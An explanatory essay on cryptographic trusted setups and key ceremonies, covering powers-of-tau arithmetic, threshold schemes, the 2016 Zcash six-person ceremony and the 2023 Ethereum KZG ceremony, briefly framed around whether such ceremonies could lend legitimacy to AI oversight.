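# Public key ceremonies and trusted setups as sources of legitimacy for AI oversight

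## What a cryptographic ceremony is

A cryptographic ceremony is a scripted event in which people create or use a secret number, either in front of witnesses or while leaving a record that others can inspect later. Operators hold ceremonies for systems in which many people depend on one secret that almost none of them can monitor. Zcash, a digital currency that hides who pays whom, held one in 2016 with six participants. The blockchain Ethereum later ran one that took contributions from the public. A few times a year, a small group gathers to use the key at the root of the internet's domain-name system. Some election authorities hold similar ceremonies to create the keys that protect ballots.

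The same cryptography could in principle let an outsider check a claim about an AI system, such as which model a company ran, without seeing the model. But most people affected could not check the mathematics themselves. Whether a ceremony could give them a good reason to accept the result depends on what ceremonies establish.

There are two kinds of ceremony, which differ in whether the secret should be destroyed or kept. In a trusted setup, people use a secret once to compute some public parameters and must then destroy it, because anyone who still holds it can cheat everybody who relies on those parameters. In a key ceremony, the secret must survive, because its custodians take it out on schedule, use it and lock it away again, perhaps for years. A key ceremony can therefore fail if the secret is lost, as well as if it is stolen or misused. *SoK* (Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, 2025), a survey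 of trusted setups, excludes the domain-name ceremonies because they are signing ceremonies, which the operators must repeat periodically.

### Keys, hashes and proofs

Much of the cryptography used in ceremonies relies on pairs of keys. When someone registers with a website under W3C's *Web Authentication*, a web standard for logging in with a cryptographic key, their device creates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which the website stores. At each login, the device computes a signature, a value that depends on both a message and the private key, and the website checks it against the public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key.

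Signing software usually runs the message through a hash function first. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing one letter of the data gives a completely different value. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, so an organisation that publishes a file's hash commits itself to that exact version of the file.

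An organisation whose signature matters to millions of people keeps its private key in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than on an ordinary computer. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without releasing it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, gives the example of a blockchain payment, where the proof shows that money moved from one address to another without revealing the addresses. Such proofs are useful only if they have soundness, the property that a false statement cannot have a proof that passes. Many of the most efficient proof systems need public parameters with a hidden mathematical pattern, called the structured reference string. Creating the pattern takes a secret, which cryptographers call toxic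 waste. Anyone who holds this secret can forge proofs. In a currency, that means they can create money, and Bottinelli points out that they could do so unnoticed.

Some proof systems avoid the problem by using parameters that anyone can derive from public data. Wang and colleagues call these transparent setups "obviously superior" on security grounds. Projects still choose the riskier trusted setups because they give the shortest proofs and the fastest checking. The need for a ceremony therefore follows from an engineering choice, and a critic can fairly ask whether the operator needed to make that choice.

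### Powers of tau

The most common trusted setup produces a string called the powers of tau, after the Greek letter τ that stands for the secret. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which software can add together. If G is a fixed public point, 5G means five copies of G added together. Computing nG from a number n is easy, but recovering n from nG is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for ordinary computers when the numbers are large. The multipliers wrap around at a large prime, the way hours on a clock wrap around at twelve.

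The string is G, τG, τ²G, τ³G and so on, for as many points as the application needs. *How do trusted setups work?* (2022), an explainer on the blog of Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, shows why this pattern is useful. A prover encodes data as a polynomial P(x) and commits to it by publishing the single point P(τ)G. The prover can compute that point from the string without knowing τ. If P(x) = x + 2, for example, the point is τG + 2G. A prover could also commit to data using points with no known relation to each other, but a verifier would then have to process every point, because changing any one of them changes what the commitment means. When each point is τ times the previous one, the verifier's work stays constant however long the data is.

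One person could pick τ, compute the string and promise to forget the number. To avoid relying on that person, a ceremony passes the string along a line of contributors. Each contributor picks a private number t and multiplies the k-th element by tᵏ, counting G as element zero. This turns τᵏG into (tτ)ᵏG, which gives a valid string for the new secret tτ without the contributor needing to know τ. The final secret is the product of all the private numbers.

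For example, suppose the multipliers wrap around at 11, so 15 counts as 4 and 25 counts as 3. Three contributors choose 3, 5 and 4.

| Stage | Private number | τ so far | Multiples of G in the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| First contributor | 3 | 3 | 1, 3, 9, 5 |
| Second contributor | 5 | 4 | 1, 4, 5, 9 |
| Third contributor | 4 | 5 | 1, 5, 3, 4 |

The final secret τ is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11, and the exponents 1, 5, 3, 4 are its successive powers. If the first two contributors collude, they know that their numbers multiply to 4 modulo 11. The third number could be anything from 1 to 10, and multiplying each of those by 4 modulo 11 gives every value from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pooling two of the three secrets therefore does not rule out any value of τ.

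That argument covers only the private numbers. The published points determine τ, and in a group this small anyone could find it by trying all ten candidates. On the curve that Ethereum uses, the prime has 77 digits, which is too large for that search. The secrecy of τ therefore depends on at least one contributor forgetting their private number and on the difficulty of reversing the multiplication. A large quantum computer would remove that difficulty, and its owner could then extract τ from a string published decades earlier, even if every contributor had followed the procedure.

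With the toy string, someone who knows that τ = 5 can forge a proof. The commitment to P(x) = x + 2 is 5G + 2G = 7G, which is also the commitment to the constant polynomial Q(x) = 7. At x = 1, P gives 3 and Q gives 7, so the forger can commit once and later "prove" either value. Finding such a pair of polynomials requires knowing τ.

Many applications can use the same powers-of-tau string, and contributors can keep adding to it. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, an open ceremony, has been running since 2019. But some popular proof systems also need a second phase of contributions specific to the program whose execution they prove, so each new program requires a new second phase, with new participants to trust.

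### What the record proves

Contributors see only points, but outsiders can still check their work using a pairing. A pairing is a function e that takes one point from each of two curve groups, whose starting points are G₁ and G₂. The output e(aG₁, bG₂) depends only on the product ab, so software can test whether one hidden number is the product of two others without revealing any of them.

In the toy string, where the ceremony also publishes τG₂ = 5G₂, each element should be five times the one before. The verifier tests whether e(3G₁, G₂) equals e(5G₁, 5G₂), which it does because 5 × 5 is 3 modulo 11. If the last contributor had published 7G₁ instead of 3G₁, the test would fail. Real strings have thousands of elements, so the software combines them with random coefficients and tests the combination.

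Another pairing check ties each contribution to the previous one. The contributor publishes tG₂, and the verifier tests whether the new τ is t times the old. For the third contributor above, 4 × 4 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11, as required. To discard the earlier contributions and publish a string for a τ of their own choosing, say 7, this contributor would have to supply 10G₂, because 4 × 10 is 7 modulo 11. They could work out the 10 only if they knew the 4, which is the product of their predecessors' secrets.

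*Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) uses a program on the Ethereum blockchain to do this checking, so that no organiser decides whose contribution counts. According to *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the program accepts an update only if the contributor proves they know t, the new string is well formed and t is not zero. A zero would wipe out every earlier contribution.

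None of these tests can show that a contributor deleted t. Wang and colleagues explain that people can copy digital data at will, so no one can prove they deleted it, apart from some theoretical quantum schemes. The record also doesn't show that t was random, or that two contributors were different people who had never colluded. Even sincere contributors can fail to delete t. Bottinelli notes that a program's variables stay in memory after the program has finished with them, and that compilers sometimes remove the instruction to erase memory because it appears to do nothing useful.

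Whoever contributes last sees the string so far and can try many values of t until the result has some property they like. Many ceremonies therefore finish by mixing in a random beacon, a public number that nobody could have known while contributions were open. One method is to repeatedly hash a Bitcoin block that the organisers named before it existed. Wang and colleagues write that with a good beacon the protocol stays secure even if every participant is malicious. That is hard to accept as a claim about secrecy, because the beacon's value is public, and contributors who had all kept their numbers could multiply it in and obtain τ. The beacon stops the last contributor from steering the result, but secrecy still depends on at least one participant discarding their number.

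These checks require the transcript, the public record of every contribution. Wang and colleagues tabulated more than 40 ceremonies and found that many had failed to preserve the intermediate values, and some even the final output. Outsiders now have only the organisers' word that those ceremonies once passed the checks.

### How much one honest participant buys

People usually summarize a trusted setup's safety with the one-honest-participant assumption, which says that the setup is safe if at least one contributor kept their secret hidden and destroyed it. "Honest" is slightly misleading, since a well-meaning contributor with malware on their laptop also counts as a failure.

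Suppose each of N contributors fails with probability p, independently of the others. The setup fails only if all of them do, which has probability pᴺ. With p = 0.5, six contributors reduce the risk to about 1.6 percent, and each additional one halves it. A large enough group can make the risk small even if each member is unreliable. With p = 0.9, the risk is about 53 percent for six contributors but about three in 100,000 for a hundred.

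The risk is pᴺ only if participants are compromised independently. Bottinelli observes that a flaw in the random number generator would make the whole computation worthless even if all the participants behaved honestly. If q is the probability of a shared flaw that compromises everyone, the risk becomes q + (1 − q)pᴺ, and adding contributors cannot reduce it below q.

| Contributors (p = 0.5) | Risk with no shared flaw | Risk with q = 0.01 |
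|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 1.0% |

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p or q for a real ceremony, but the overall pattern does not depend on them. In this example, adding contributors beyond the first ten or so achieves almost nothing, and only reducing q still helps. *How do trusted setups work?* accordingly calls for larger crowds and also recommends that participants use several independently written programs on different operating systems. Readers cannot tell from headline participation numbers whether participants used such a variety of software. Those numbers may also overstate N, because one person can contribute to an open ceremony many times under different names.

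### When the secret has to survive

A key ceremony cannot use this arithmetic, because someone must be able to use the key afterward. Its designers usually choose a threshold scheme, which splits a secret among n holders so that any k of them can use it together but fewer than k cannot.

For k = 2, the dealer can use a straight line. If the secret is 5, again working modulo 11, the dealer might choose the line f(x) = 5 + 4x and give the three holders f(1) = 9, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 6. Any two holders can use their points to work out the line and read the secret from its value at x = 0. A single holder can't narrow down the secret, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that holder's point. For larger k, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

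In a threshold scheme with n shares, any k holders can collude to steal the secret, and losing n − k + 1 shares destroys it permanently. In a three-of-seven scheme, those numbers are three and five. A trusted setup behaves like the case where k equals n. Everyone must collude to steal the secret, and losing one share makes it unrecoverable, which is the purpose of the setup. If each participant is independently dishonest with probability 0.5, the secret can be stolen 77 percent of the time in a three-of-seven scheme and 0.8 percent of the time in a seven-person trusted setup. Adding holders to a threshold scheme with k fixed makes theft easier, while adding contributors to a trusted setup makes it harder.

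Key ceremonies use procedure to make up for their weaker mathematical guarantees. *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the routine. Before anyone touches the key, the participants check that the HSM has stayed in its secure location, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its logs show no use since the last ceremony. They also compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with those recorded last time. They proceed only if they can confirm all of this. After signing, they reseal everything, record the new serial numbers and publish the recordings. Each ceremony thus checks the period since the previous one, and outsiders who rely on the key are relying on an unbroken chain of these checks. In a trusted setup, each contributor's secret can leak at only one point, but a leaked copy remains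 dangerous for as long as people use the parameters.

### The people in the protocol

The word "ceremony" entered computer security with a broader meaning. Carl Ellison, a security engineer, set it out in a 2007 paper and credited the term to Jesse Walker, a colleague at Intel. An ordinary protocol specifies the messages that machines exchange. Ellison's ceremonies, as *A Proposed Framework for Analysing Security Ceremonies* (2012) quotes him, extend protocols "by also including human beings, user interfaces, key provisioning" and the rest of the workflow. *Ceremony Analysis*, by Radke, Boyd and colleagues, draws from the same 2007 paper the rule that nothing is out-of-band. If a system's security depends on someone reading a screen correctly or carrying a disc across a room, an analyst has to examine those actions as part of the system.

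Their main example, adapted from Ellison, is a secure web connection. An attacker gives a user's browser the name of a real site with the attacker's own address. The browser displays only the name, and the user clicks. The browser then sets up a properly encrypted connection to the attacker, who sets up another to the real site and passes the traffic along, reading the password on the way. Both connections work exactly as the protocol specifies, but the attack succeeds because the user never saw the address.

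By Ellison's definition, every login is a ceremony, and the W3C standard uses the word for registering and logging in. Trusted setups and key ceremonies are special cases with elaborate human steps that the organisers display publicly. Ellison's rule fits them well, because buying the laptop, generating the randomness and wiping the disk appear nowhere in the equations for τ, yet the one-honest-participant assumption is entirely about these steps. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish a setup protocol, which comes with a mathematical proof, from a setup ceremony, whose details practitioners have often improvised.

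Radke and colleagues add that the analysis of a ceremony holds for only one context of use. If different users with different habits adopt the same protocols, someone has to redo the analysis. A procedure that satisfies cryptographers may not convince people who don't know what a pairing check does.

### Acceptance and desert

The word "legitimacy" has two senses. In one, a power is legitimate if people accept that its holder rightfully holds and exercises it. In the other, it is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance, whatever people think. Surveys and behaviour can show whether people accept a power, but judging whether it deserves acceptance requires an argument about whether it meets the right standards. For a ceremony, those standards include whether the secret is in fact safe.

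Public acceptance of a ceremony can differ from what its security warrants. An operator with a hidden copy of the secret could stage an impeccable event, with cameras and sealed bags, and win undeserved acceptance. A sound setup gets less acceptance than it deserves if nobody has heard of it or the public takes it for a stunt.

Writers on ceremonies tend to conflate producing trust with earning it. APNIC holds that a ceremony consists of codified acts and witnesses, and that trust comes from "both the performance and the audience". This seems right as a description of what organisers hope for, but APNIC offers no measurement of anyone's trust, and a performance can produce trust even when it isn't deserved. The sealed bags are a better reason to trust a ceremony, because a broken seal is evidence that something went wrong, whoever is watching.

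Unlike a key ceremony, an open trusted setup can give people a reason to believe in the result without trusting anyone else who took part. Wang and colleagues remark that a person who trusts none of the other participants is welcome to contribute. Contributors who destroy their own number have such a reason, though they still have to trust the software that generated the number and the mathematics behind the string. Few people can check either, so for most contributors the strength of this reason depends on how reliable the programmers and auditors are.

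## The Zcash ceremony of 2016

The first Zcash ceremony was by invitation only. Zooko Wilcox, chief executive of the company building the currency, chose the other five participants. Anyone who later used Zcash had to decide whether to believe the six of them.

Zcash needed a trusted setup because its private payments hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. Bitcoin publishes every transaction, so anyone can add up the coins and notice if someone spends money that never existed. Software that checks a private Zcash payment can't see the amount, so it uses the parameters from the ceremony to check a zero-knowledge proof that the sums balance. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, which Wilcox wrote soon after the event, explains that a thief with the toxic waste could counterfeit coins but could not read other people's payments or take their money.

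Counterfeits would still dilute everyone else's coins, and quite possibly nobody would notice. Wilcox recalls a bug that once let someone create 184 billion bitcoins. Bitcoin's users could catch it because they could see the transactions, an advantage Zcash's users would not have.

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who took part in the ceremony despite his doubts, thought Zcash's secret was harder to protect than the key at the root of the domain-name system. He argues that someone who stole the domain-name key would still have to find a buyer or another way to profit from it, whereas someone who stole Zcash's secret could create counterfeit coins.

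### Three days in October

The participants worked from six places, and three of them went by names that Wilcox had made up.

| Participant | Name the others knew | Background | Real name revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooko Wilcox | his own | Chief executive of the Zcash company | At the start |
| Andrew Miller | his own | Computer scientist and adviser to Zcash | At the start |
| Peter Van Valkenburgh | his own | Research director at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group | At the start |
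| Derek Hinch | Moses Spears | Consultant at the security firm NCC Group | 23 October 2016 |
| Peter Todd | Fabrice Renault | Bitcoin developer and critic of Zcash | 27 October 2016 |
| Edward Snowden | John Dobbertin | Former National Security Agency contractor | April 2022 |

On Friday 21 October, Wilcox met a journalist, Morgen Peck, and a film-maker in a coffee shop in Boulder, Colorado. Radiolab's audio documentary *The Ceremony* (2021) follows them from there, using recordings from the weekend. They switched off their phones, used a paper map to get to Denver and bought a desktop computer. An attacker who did not know which shop they would visit could hardly have tampered with the stock. Back in Boulder, they drove from hotel to hotel until they found an available room with a wired internet connection. They unplugged the television and pulled the table about five feet from the wall,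 in case spies had set up an antenna in the next room. They also installed four security cameras that filmed each other and were too old to have radios, and Wilcox slept with his arm around the computer.

Todd spent the same day making himself hard to follow. He had booked a flight to one airport in British Columbia as a decoy, then bought a ticket to Vancouver at the counter that morning. He picked a car rental company at random, bought a gaming laptop in a shop and removed its wireless adapter and drives before switching it on for the first time. He planned to run the computation inside the moving car, where anyone trying to spy on the machine would have to tail him down an empty highway. He put the laptop in a cardboard box lined with aluminium foil to block radio signals.

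Each station had two computers. One, called the compute node, would hold the secret and never touched a network, while the other was connected to the internet. Participants carried messages between them on DVDs, an arrangement known as an air gap. Wilcox admits that a maliciously written disc might still exploit a bug in the DVD drive. He hoped discs would be harder to exploit than a network connection, but he was not certain.

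The computation began on Saturday. Each participant typed random keys, and the compute node mixed the keystrokes with its own randomness to produce a secret share. It then displayed a commitment, a short value that fixed the share without revealing it, and the participant typed this into the networked machine. Because all six committed before any of them saw the others' work, the last participant could not choose a share to steer the result. Once they had committed, however, no one else could join, and all six had to stay to the end.

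A message then travelled around the stations three times. Each participant downloaded the previous station's output, burned it to a disc, carried it to the compute node, waited while the machine added its share, and used another disc to send the result onward. Todd was last in line, and his three computations took roughly 30, 90 and 15 minutes, with hours of waiting between them. On Sunday morning he overslept with his phones off, and the others didn't know where he was. His mobile connection failed during the last upload of the ceremony, and he had to drive into Prince George to finish it.

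The discs also served as evidence. They were write-once, so an intruder who took over a compute node could not have gone back and erased the messages that let them in. If someone later finds a bug in one of the DVD drives, investigators can check whether any message exploited it. The team also linked all the messages in a hash chain, in which each hash depends on everything before it. They posted the chain to Twitter and the Internet Archive and recorded a timestamp for it in the Bitcoin blockchain. Nobody can now alter a message without contradicting those copies. But a timestamp proves only that some data existed by a certain date, and the chain covers only what passed between the stations, so it would not reveal whether someone had read a share straight out of a machine's memory.

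Switching off a compute node should have erased its share, which it held only in working memory, but Wilcox and Todd also destroyed hardware. *Can This Man Build a Better Bitcoin?* (Hackett, 2017) describes a video of Wilcox and his family attacking his computer with an angle grinder and a sledgehammer on Sunday night in a backyard in Longmont, Colorado, then throwing the pieces on a fire. The next day, Todd took his laptop to a patch of cleared forest and blackened its components with a propane torch. He had argued beforehand that some stations should keep their machines for forensic examination, especially the stations that attackers were most likely to have reached, because destroying a machine also destroys the evidence of a break-in.

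### Secret until it was over

Wilcox told the public nothing about the date, the participants or the software until the ceremony had finished. Attackers could not prepare for an event they didn't know about. The false names protected three of the participants even if someone was eavesdropping on the group's messages or had already compromised one of its members.

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, thought that a sound design should not need this secrecy. He told Peck, who quotes him in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, that nothing should have to stay secret except the shares. Wilcox replied that secrecy was only an extra layer on top of the six-way split. It probably made some attacks harder, since an attacker who hopes to read a secret from a computer's noise or radio emissions needs to study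 the software first.

The people who would later have to rely on the result could not object to the procedure in advance, ask to attend or offer to contribute. Only a handful of people inside the company could review the code before it ran. The company published the source afterward and invited readers to report flaws, but the parameters already existed, so fixing a serious flaw would have required another ceremony. Outsiders received recordings and written accounts that the organisers had selected, and the word of one reporter, whom Wilcox had invited.

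Peck acknowledged that she could vouch for little. She saw that the computer was new, that someone removed its wireless card and hard drive, that no intruder entered the room while she was watching, and that the memory chips burned. She could not audit the software, because she lacked the training and had no access to the code. She was present at only one of the six stations.

One participant, "John Dobbertin", stayed anonymous for five and a half years. Locke (2022), in *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*, reports that Snowden identified himself as Dobbertin in a leaked video by Zcash Media, a group that makes educational films about the currency. Snowden said that academic cryptographers he trusted were working on the project, and that he was happy to help with a scheme that needed many people in the hope that one of them had escaped compromise. Many users would have found his involvement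 reassuring, because he had given up his career and his country to expose an intelligence agency, but they didn't know he was Dobbertin. Radiolab's list of the stations' locations includes none in Russia, where Snowden had asylum, so either the list is wrong or the organisers had disguised his location as well. By the time he came forward, Zcash had replaced the parameters he helped create. Willems notes that the project regenerated them in 2018, after a flaw was discovered.

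### The phone on the bed

On Saturday evening, Wilcox was on a Google video call with Van Valkenburgh when he heard an echo coming from Peck's phone, on one of the hotel beds. Peck had not joined the call and was not on the list of participants. When Wilcox muted his microphone, the phone played only Van Valkenburgh's voice. When he unmuted it, the phone also played his own voice a fraction of a second late, which suggested that the sound was reaching it through the internet. The sound stopped while they were checking which programs were running.

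Wilcox guessed that an attacker had been listening through the phone and had switched on its speaker by mistake. He considered abandoning the ceremony, then decided to remove the phone from the room and change nothing else. In the domain-name ceremonies that APNIC describes, participants proceed only if every check passes. Wilcox appears to have had no such rule. He made the decision himself, on the spot, and had a strong interest in finishing.

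He may still have been right. Peck took the question to Eran Tromer, who had helped invent Zcash's protocol. Tromer's research group had once extracted a key from a laptop by recording the sounds it made, and had managed this even with a mobile phone very close to the machine. Tromer thought it extremely unlikely that Peck's phone could have done the same from several feet away, because modern computers mostly make such noises at frequencies too high for a phone to pick up. His attack also required sending the target specially chosen messages, which would have shown up on the discs. Tromer worked for the company, but other specialists can check his reasons. The phone might have recorded Wilcox's typing, since it was on and in the room until the echo began, but the compute node had added its own randomness to the keystrokes. An attacker who did learn Wilcox's share would still have needed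 the other five.

Nobody established what had happened. When Peck wrote her account, a first examination of the phone had found no cause, and the phone was on its way to a professional security firm. Todd later said he had pressed the Zcash team about it on Twitter and never received a proper answer. Wilcox burned the other piece of evidence, the compute node, the following night, although it was the machine to keep under Todd's rule because its station was the only one that had reported a possible intrusion.

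### The participant hired to attack

"Moses Spears" was a security consultant the company was paying. Only Wilcox, his brother Nathan (the company's chief technology officer), and NCC Group knew about the arrangement. Electric Coin Company's 2017 post *Ceremony Audit Results* explains that they hid it even from the engineers because they hoped to catch an attacker in the act.

Hinch ran a real station in NCC Group's secure facility in Austin, Texas. He also built a replica of the compute node alongside it and tried to break into the replica. According to CoinDesk's *Zcash Audit Finds No Serious Issues in Launch Ceremony Security*, the company gave him full administrative access to the replica and passwords that turned off some of its protections. His remote attacks still failed. He had one partial success with a FireWire card, which can read a computer's memory directly, but he had to install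 it before the ceremony started. The card copied 2.2 of the replica's 8 gigabytes of memory, which did not include the secret share. He recommended that future participants check their machines for such components. NCC Group also examined the boot discs and its building's security footage, and concluded that nobody had compromised its real compute node.

This is the best evidence for any of the six stations. A professional tried hard to steal the share and reported the attack that partly worked. The company pointed out that one uncompromised station is enough, so a clean result in Austin supported the whole ceremony. It also acknowledged that forensic work can never prove that no compromise occurred.

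In its audit, NCC Group looked for malicious programs and attempts to use the network, and found neither. But a saboteur could have obtained all six shares without either, by altering the software so that its "random" numbers followed a pattern known only to them. The compute node would have behaved normally, and the saboteur could have worked out its share elsewhere. An exact copy of the disc would have had the same defect, so attacking the replica would not have revealed it.

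### Six people and one disc

In the post announcing the ceremony, Wilcox wrote that all six participants could have colluded, "making video footage and all", and performed the whole event as a stage-magic trick. He had chosen people he believed would never do that, but he accepted that readers who did not know them might want other safeguards. Todd more bluntly told readers who did not trust him to stop reading, because neither he nor anyone else could prove to a third party that the six had not kept the key.

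Defenders of the ceremony reply that only one of the six stations had to avoid compromise. In CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*, Todd put the chance that he had finished without being compromised at between 50 and 90 percent, but reminded the reporter that one good station was enough. Alessandro Chiesa, another inventor of the underlying protocol, said there was only a vanishingly small chance that all six were compromised. If the stations failed independently and each had Todd's odds, the chance of all six failing would be between one in a million and one in 64.

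But the stations were not independent, because every compute node started from a disc with the same Linux system and ceremony software. Someone who had tampered with that software before the participants downloaded it could have obtained every share with a single attack. The altered software could have made the random numbers predictable or hidden the shares in the outgoing messages, and Todd's drive through British Columbia would not have prevented either.

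Publishing the source code does not settle this, because the computers ran a compiled version that might not match it. The usual solution is a deterministic build, which always turns the same source into exactly the same file. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare the hash of their result with the hash of the disc. The company intended its build to be deterministic, and Todd kept his disc so that somebody could audit it. He warned in his original account that the ceremony meant nothing until someone did the audit. He later took the account down, leaving a note that he was waiting for answers about the builds. He added that he no longer thought the setup deserved to be called multi-party computation, a calculation that several people share without revealing their inputs.

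In a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd described problems with repeating the build. People who tried ran into a broken link. The build script specified the latest stable version of the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, instead of the version that the team had used. Anyone who ran the script after the next compiler update would get a different file. Even if the files had matched, people would still have had to trust the compiler, which had come out only the day before, and the ready-made copy of Linux that the build started from, which was hundreds of megabytes in size. Todd thought that nobody could realistically take either apart to see what it did. He said that he might now prefer a setup by one person who openly asks for trust.

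Todd had found a route of attack that nobody had checked, but neither he nor anyone else has produced evidence that the disc was tampered with. He also overstates the problem when he describes the six stations as essentially one party. If the disc was clean, splitting the setup among six participants still protected Zcash against a burglar or a bribed or careless participant, any of whom could have ruined a setup run by one person. Users needed the disc to be clean and at least one of the six participants to be careful and honest. The defenders answer the concern about the participants well but do not address the disc.

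The stations also shared an organiser. Wilcox chose the participants, and his company supplied the software, hired the auditor and the film-maker, and invited the journalist. None of this is evidence of fraud, and a dishonest organiser would have been unwise to invite Todd, who had publicly criticised the setup. Wilcox told him that taking part would put him in the best position to scrutinise it. A critic's testimony is worth more than a supporter's, because a critic has more reason to report misconduct. But Todd could vouch for very little beyond his own conduct, because he had not seen the source code when he ran the software and later said he did not know what his compute node had done.

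### Security theater

The title of CoinDesk's article borrows the phrase "security theater", which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularized for measures meant mainly to make people feel safer. Todd also used the phrase. It fits some of the weekend, including the wizard's hat that Wilcox bought on the way to the computer shop and wore to the bonfire. But most of the precautions had a practical function. For example, an attacker would have more trouble reaching a computer without a radio or altering data on a write-once disc.

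The charge is more convincing as a complaint about where the visible effort went. The foil, the cameras and the torch all protected individual stations, but the ceremony was already strong there because an attacker had to compromise all six. The weak point was the software the stations shared, and checking it would have been slow, dull work that nobody could film. Someone who judged the ceremony by its most memorable scenes would have trusted it for the wrong reasons.

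Greg Slepak, who runs a non-profit called okTurtles and had criticised the plan for months, objected that everyone else on the planet had to believe six people. He considered intelligence agencies the most likely attackers, since they had both the resources and a motive to control a rival form of money. Wilcox replied with what he called the "half-life of doubt", the idea that the longer the currency held growing sums without a hack, the less reason anyone would have to worry. This would be persuasive if people could see counterfeiting, but in a currency that hides amounts, a thief could create coins slowly without anyone noticing.

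It is hard to tell whether the ceremony made anyone trust Zcash. The launch price passed $4,000 a coin, which a Radiolab host took as a sign that it had. But Peck reports that the price fell below $1,000 by the next day and to around $100 within a month, with no news of a leaked secret, so other things were evidently moving it. JPMorgan Chase's adoption of Zcash's technology for its own payments platform is more informative. Wilcox had split the secret six ways so that people would not have to take his word for it, but the head of the bank's blockchain programme told Hackett that her long acquaintance with him had brought the two sides together, and its lead blockchain engineer cited his reputation for backing only things he believed in.

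For people who knew none of the six participants, he proposed that a future version of Zcash let anyone measure the total number of coins in circulation. Anyone could then detect counterfeiting, whether it came from the toxic waste or another flaw.

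## The Ethereum KZG ceremony

For its next trusted setup, Zcash stopped using a fixed list of participants, where a single dropout could have halted the computation. In 2017, the cryptographers Bowe, Gabizon and Miers published a protocol in which each contributor takes one turn and then leaves. Wang and colleagues explain that the protocol needs no initial commitments because the organisers mix in a random beacon at the end.

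Zcash used this protocol in 2017 and 2018 for a ceremony called Powers of Tau and for the second phase that followed it. Wang and colleagues count 87 contributions to the first phase and 91 to the second. Kobi Gurkan, who had helped run another project's setup, recalled on the podcast Zero Knowledge in 2023 that someone on the Zcash team still chose who went next, through a mailing list. Anyone the team left out would have had to complain in public.

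Andrew Miller, who had run one of the six stations in 2016, took part again. He and Ryan Pierce carried a Geiger counter and an artifact from Chernobyl onto an aeroplane and used the radioactivity as their source of randomness. Nobody can predict when an atom will decay, and an eavesdropper would have had trouble getting close. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2022, evidently a misprint for 2023) later used the flight as an example for other contributors. The Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, was recruiting a much larger group of contributors.

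Zcash's protocol could also have accepted many participants, but each turn in the first phase took about two and a half hours and involved 1.1 gigabytes of data. At that pace, the 141,416 contributions that Ethereum collected in 2023 would have taken about 40 years. Ethereum could invite everyone because it needed a much shorter string, and a browser could finish a turn in about 15 seconds.

### What Ethereum needed the string for

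Ethereum can process only a few transactions each second, so much of its traffic has moved to rollups. These are separate networks that process transactions in batches and post a record of each batch to Ethereum, where others can check it. Posting these records was expensive, and an upgrade called proto-danksharding, or EIP-4844, was designed to make it cheaper by letting a short commitment represent each batch.

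The commitments are called KZG after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, who published the scheme in 2010. Each commitment is a single point P(τ)G, where the polynomial P represents the batch. A prover supplies one more point to show that the batch has a particular value in a particular place. Someone who knew τ could pass off one batch as another. According to Wang and colleagues, no known scheme has both constant-size proofs and constant checking time without a trusted setup.

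Carl Beekhuizen, a researcher at the Foundation, told Zero Knowledge that people "should really avoid" ceremonies, since each one is a potential point of failure. Ethereum might have avoided this one by borrowing an existing string. The string from *Perpetual Powers of Tau* could not be used because it is on a different elliptic curve and nobody knows how to convert it efficiently. Zcash's string is on the right curve, but Beekhuizen also wanted one of exactly the right length. A person with 4,096 points can't commit to a polynomial with more than 4,096 coefficients. If a longer string for the same τ exists, a cheater can use the extra points to commit to a longer polynomial, so the software has to test for that.

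Gurkan objected that the team could cut an existing string to length and add new contributions. This seems right, because once one honest contributor has multiplied the shortened string by a new secret, nobody has the extra points for the new τ. Beekhuizen conceded that the matter wasn't simple and said the team had debated it for months. They decided to start with every secret equal to 1, so that nobody could ask where the initial numbers had come from.

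Trent Van Epps, who organised the ceremony with Beekhuizen, said he would have wanted a new one even if another blockchain had already produced a string with the right curve and length. His reason was that Ethereum's users might not have had a chance to take part in the other ceremony.

### From login to receipt

A contributor opened the ceremony's website on a computer (phones did not work) and signed in with an Ethereum address or an account at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *KZG Ceremony Content*, the Ethereum Foundation's draft of the site's text, describes three sources of randomness. The contributor typed a secret, the browser generated random data, and the software recorded the cursor's path as the contributor moved it around the page. The suggestions for the secret were "A hope for the future, or the name of someone dear", with random characters added. A name is easy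 to guess, so most of the randomness had to come from the data the browser generated.

The browser used these inputs to make four secret numbers, one for each of the four strings the ceremony was building, which had 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 elements. The rules required the four secrets to be different, presumably to keep each string's length fixed, since a shared τ would have let people extend the shortest string with points from the longest. Contributors with an Ethereum address could also sign the public values derived from their secrets, which tied the contribution to that address.

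The contributor then waited in a lobby, with the page open and the computer awake. A server called the sequencer chose the next person at random. When Beekhuizen and Van Epps spoke to Zero Knowledge, about 4,000 people were waiting. Even with 15-second turns, clearing that lobby would have taken nearly 17 hours.

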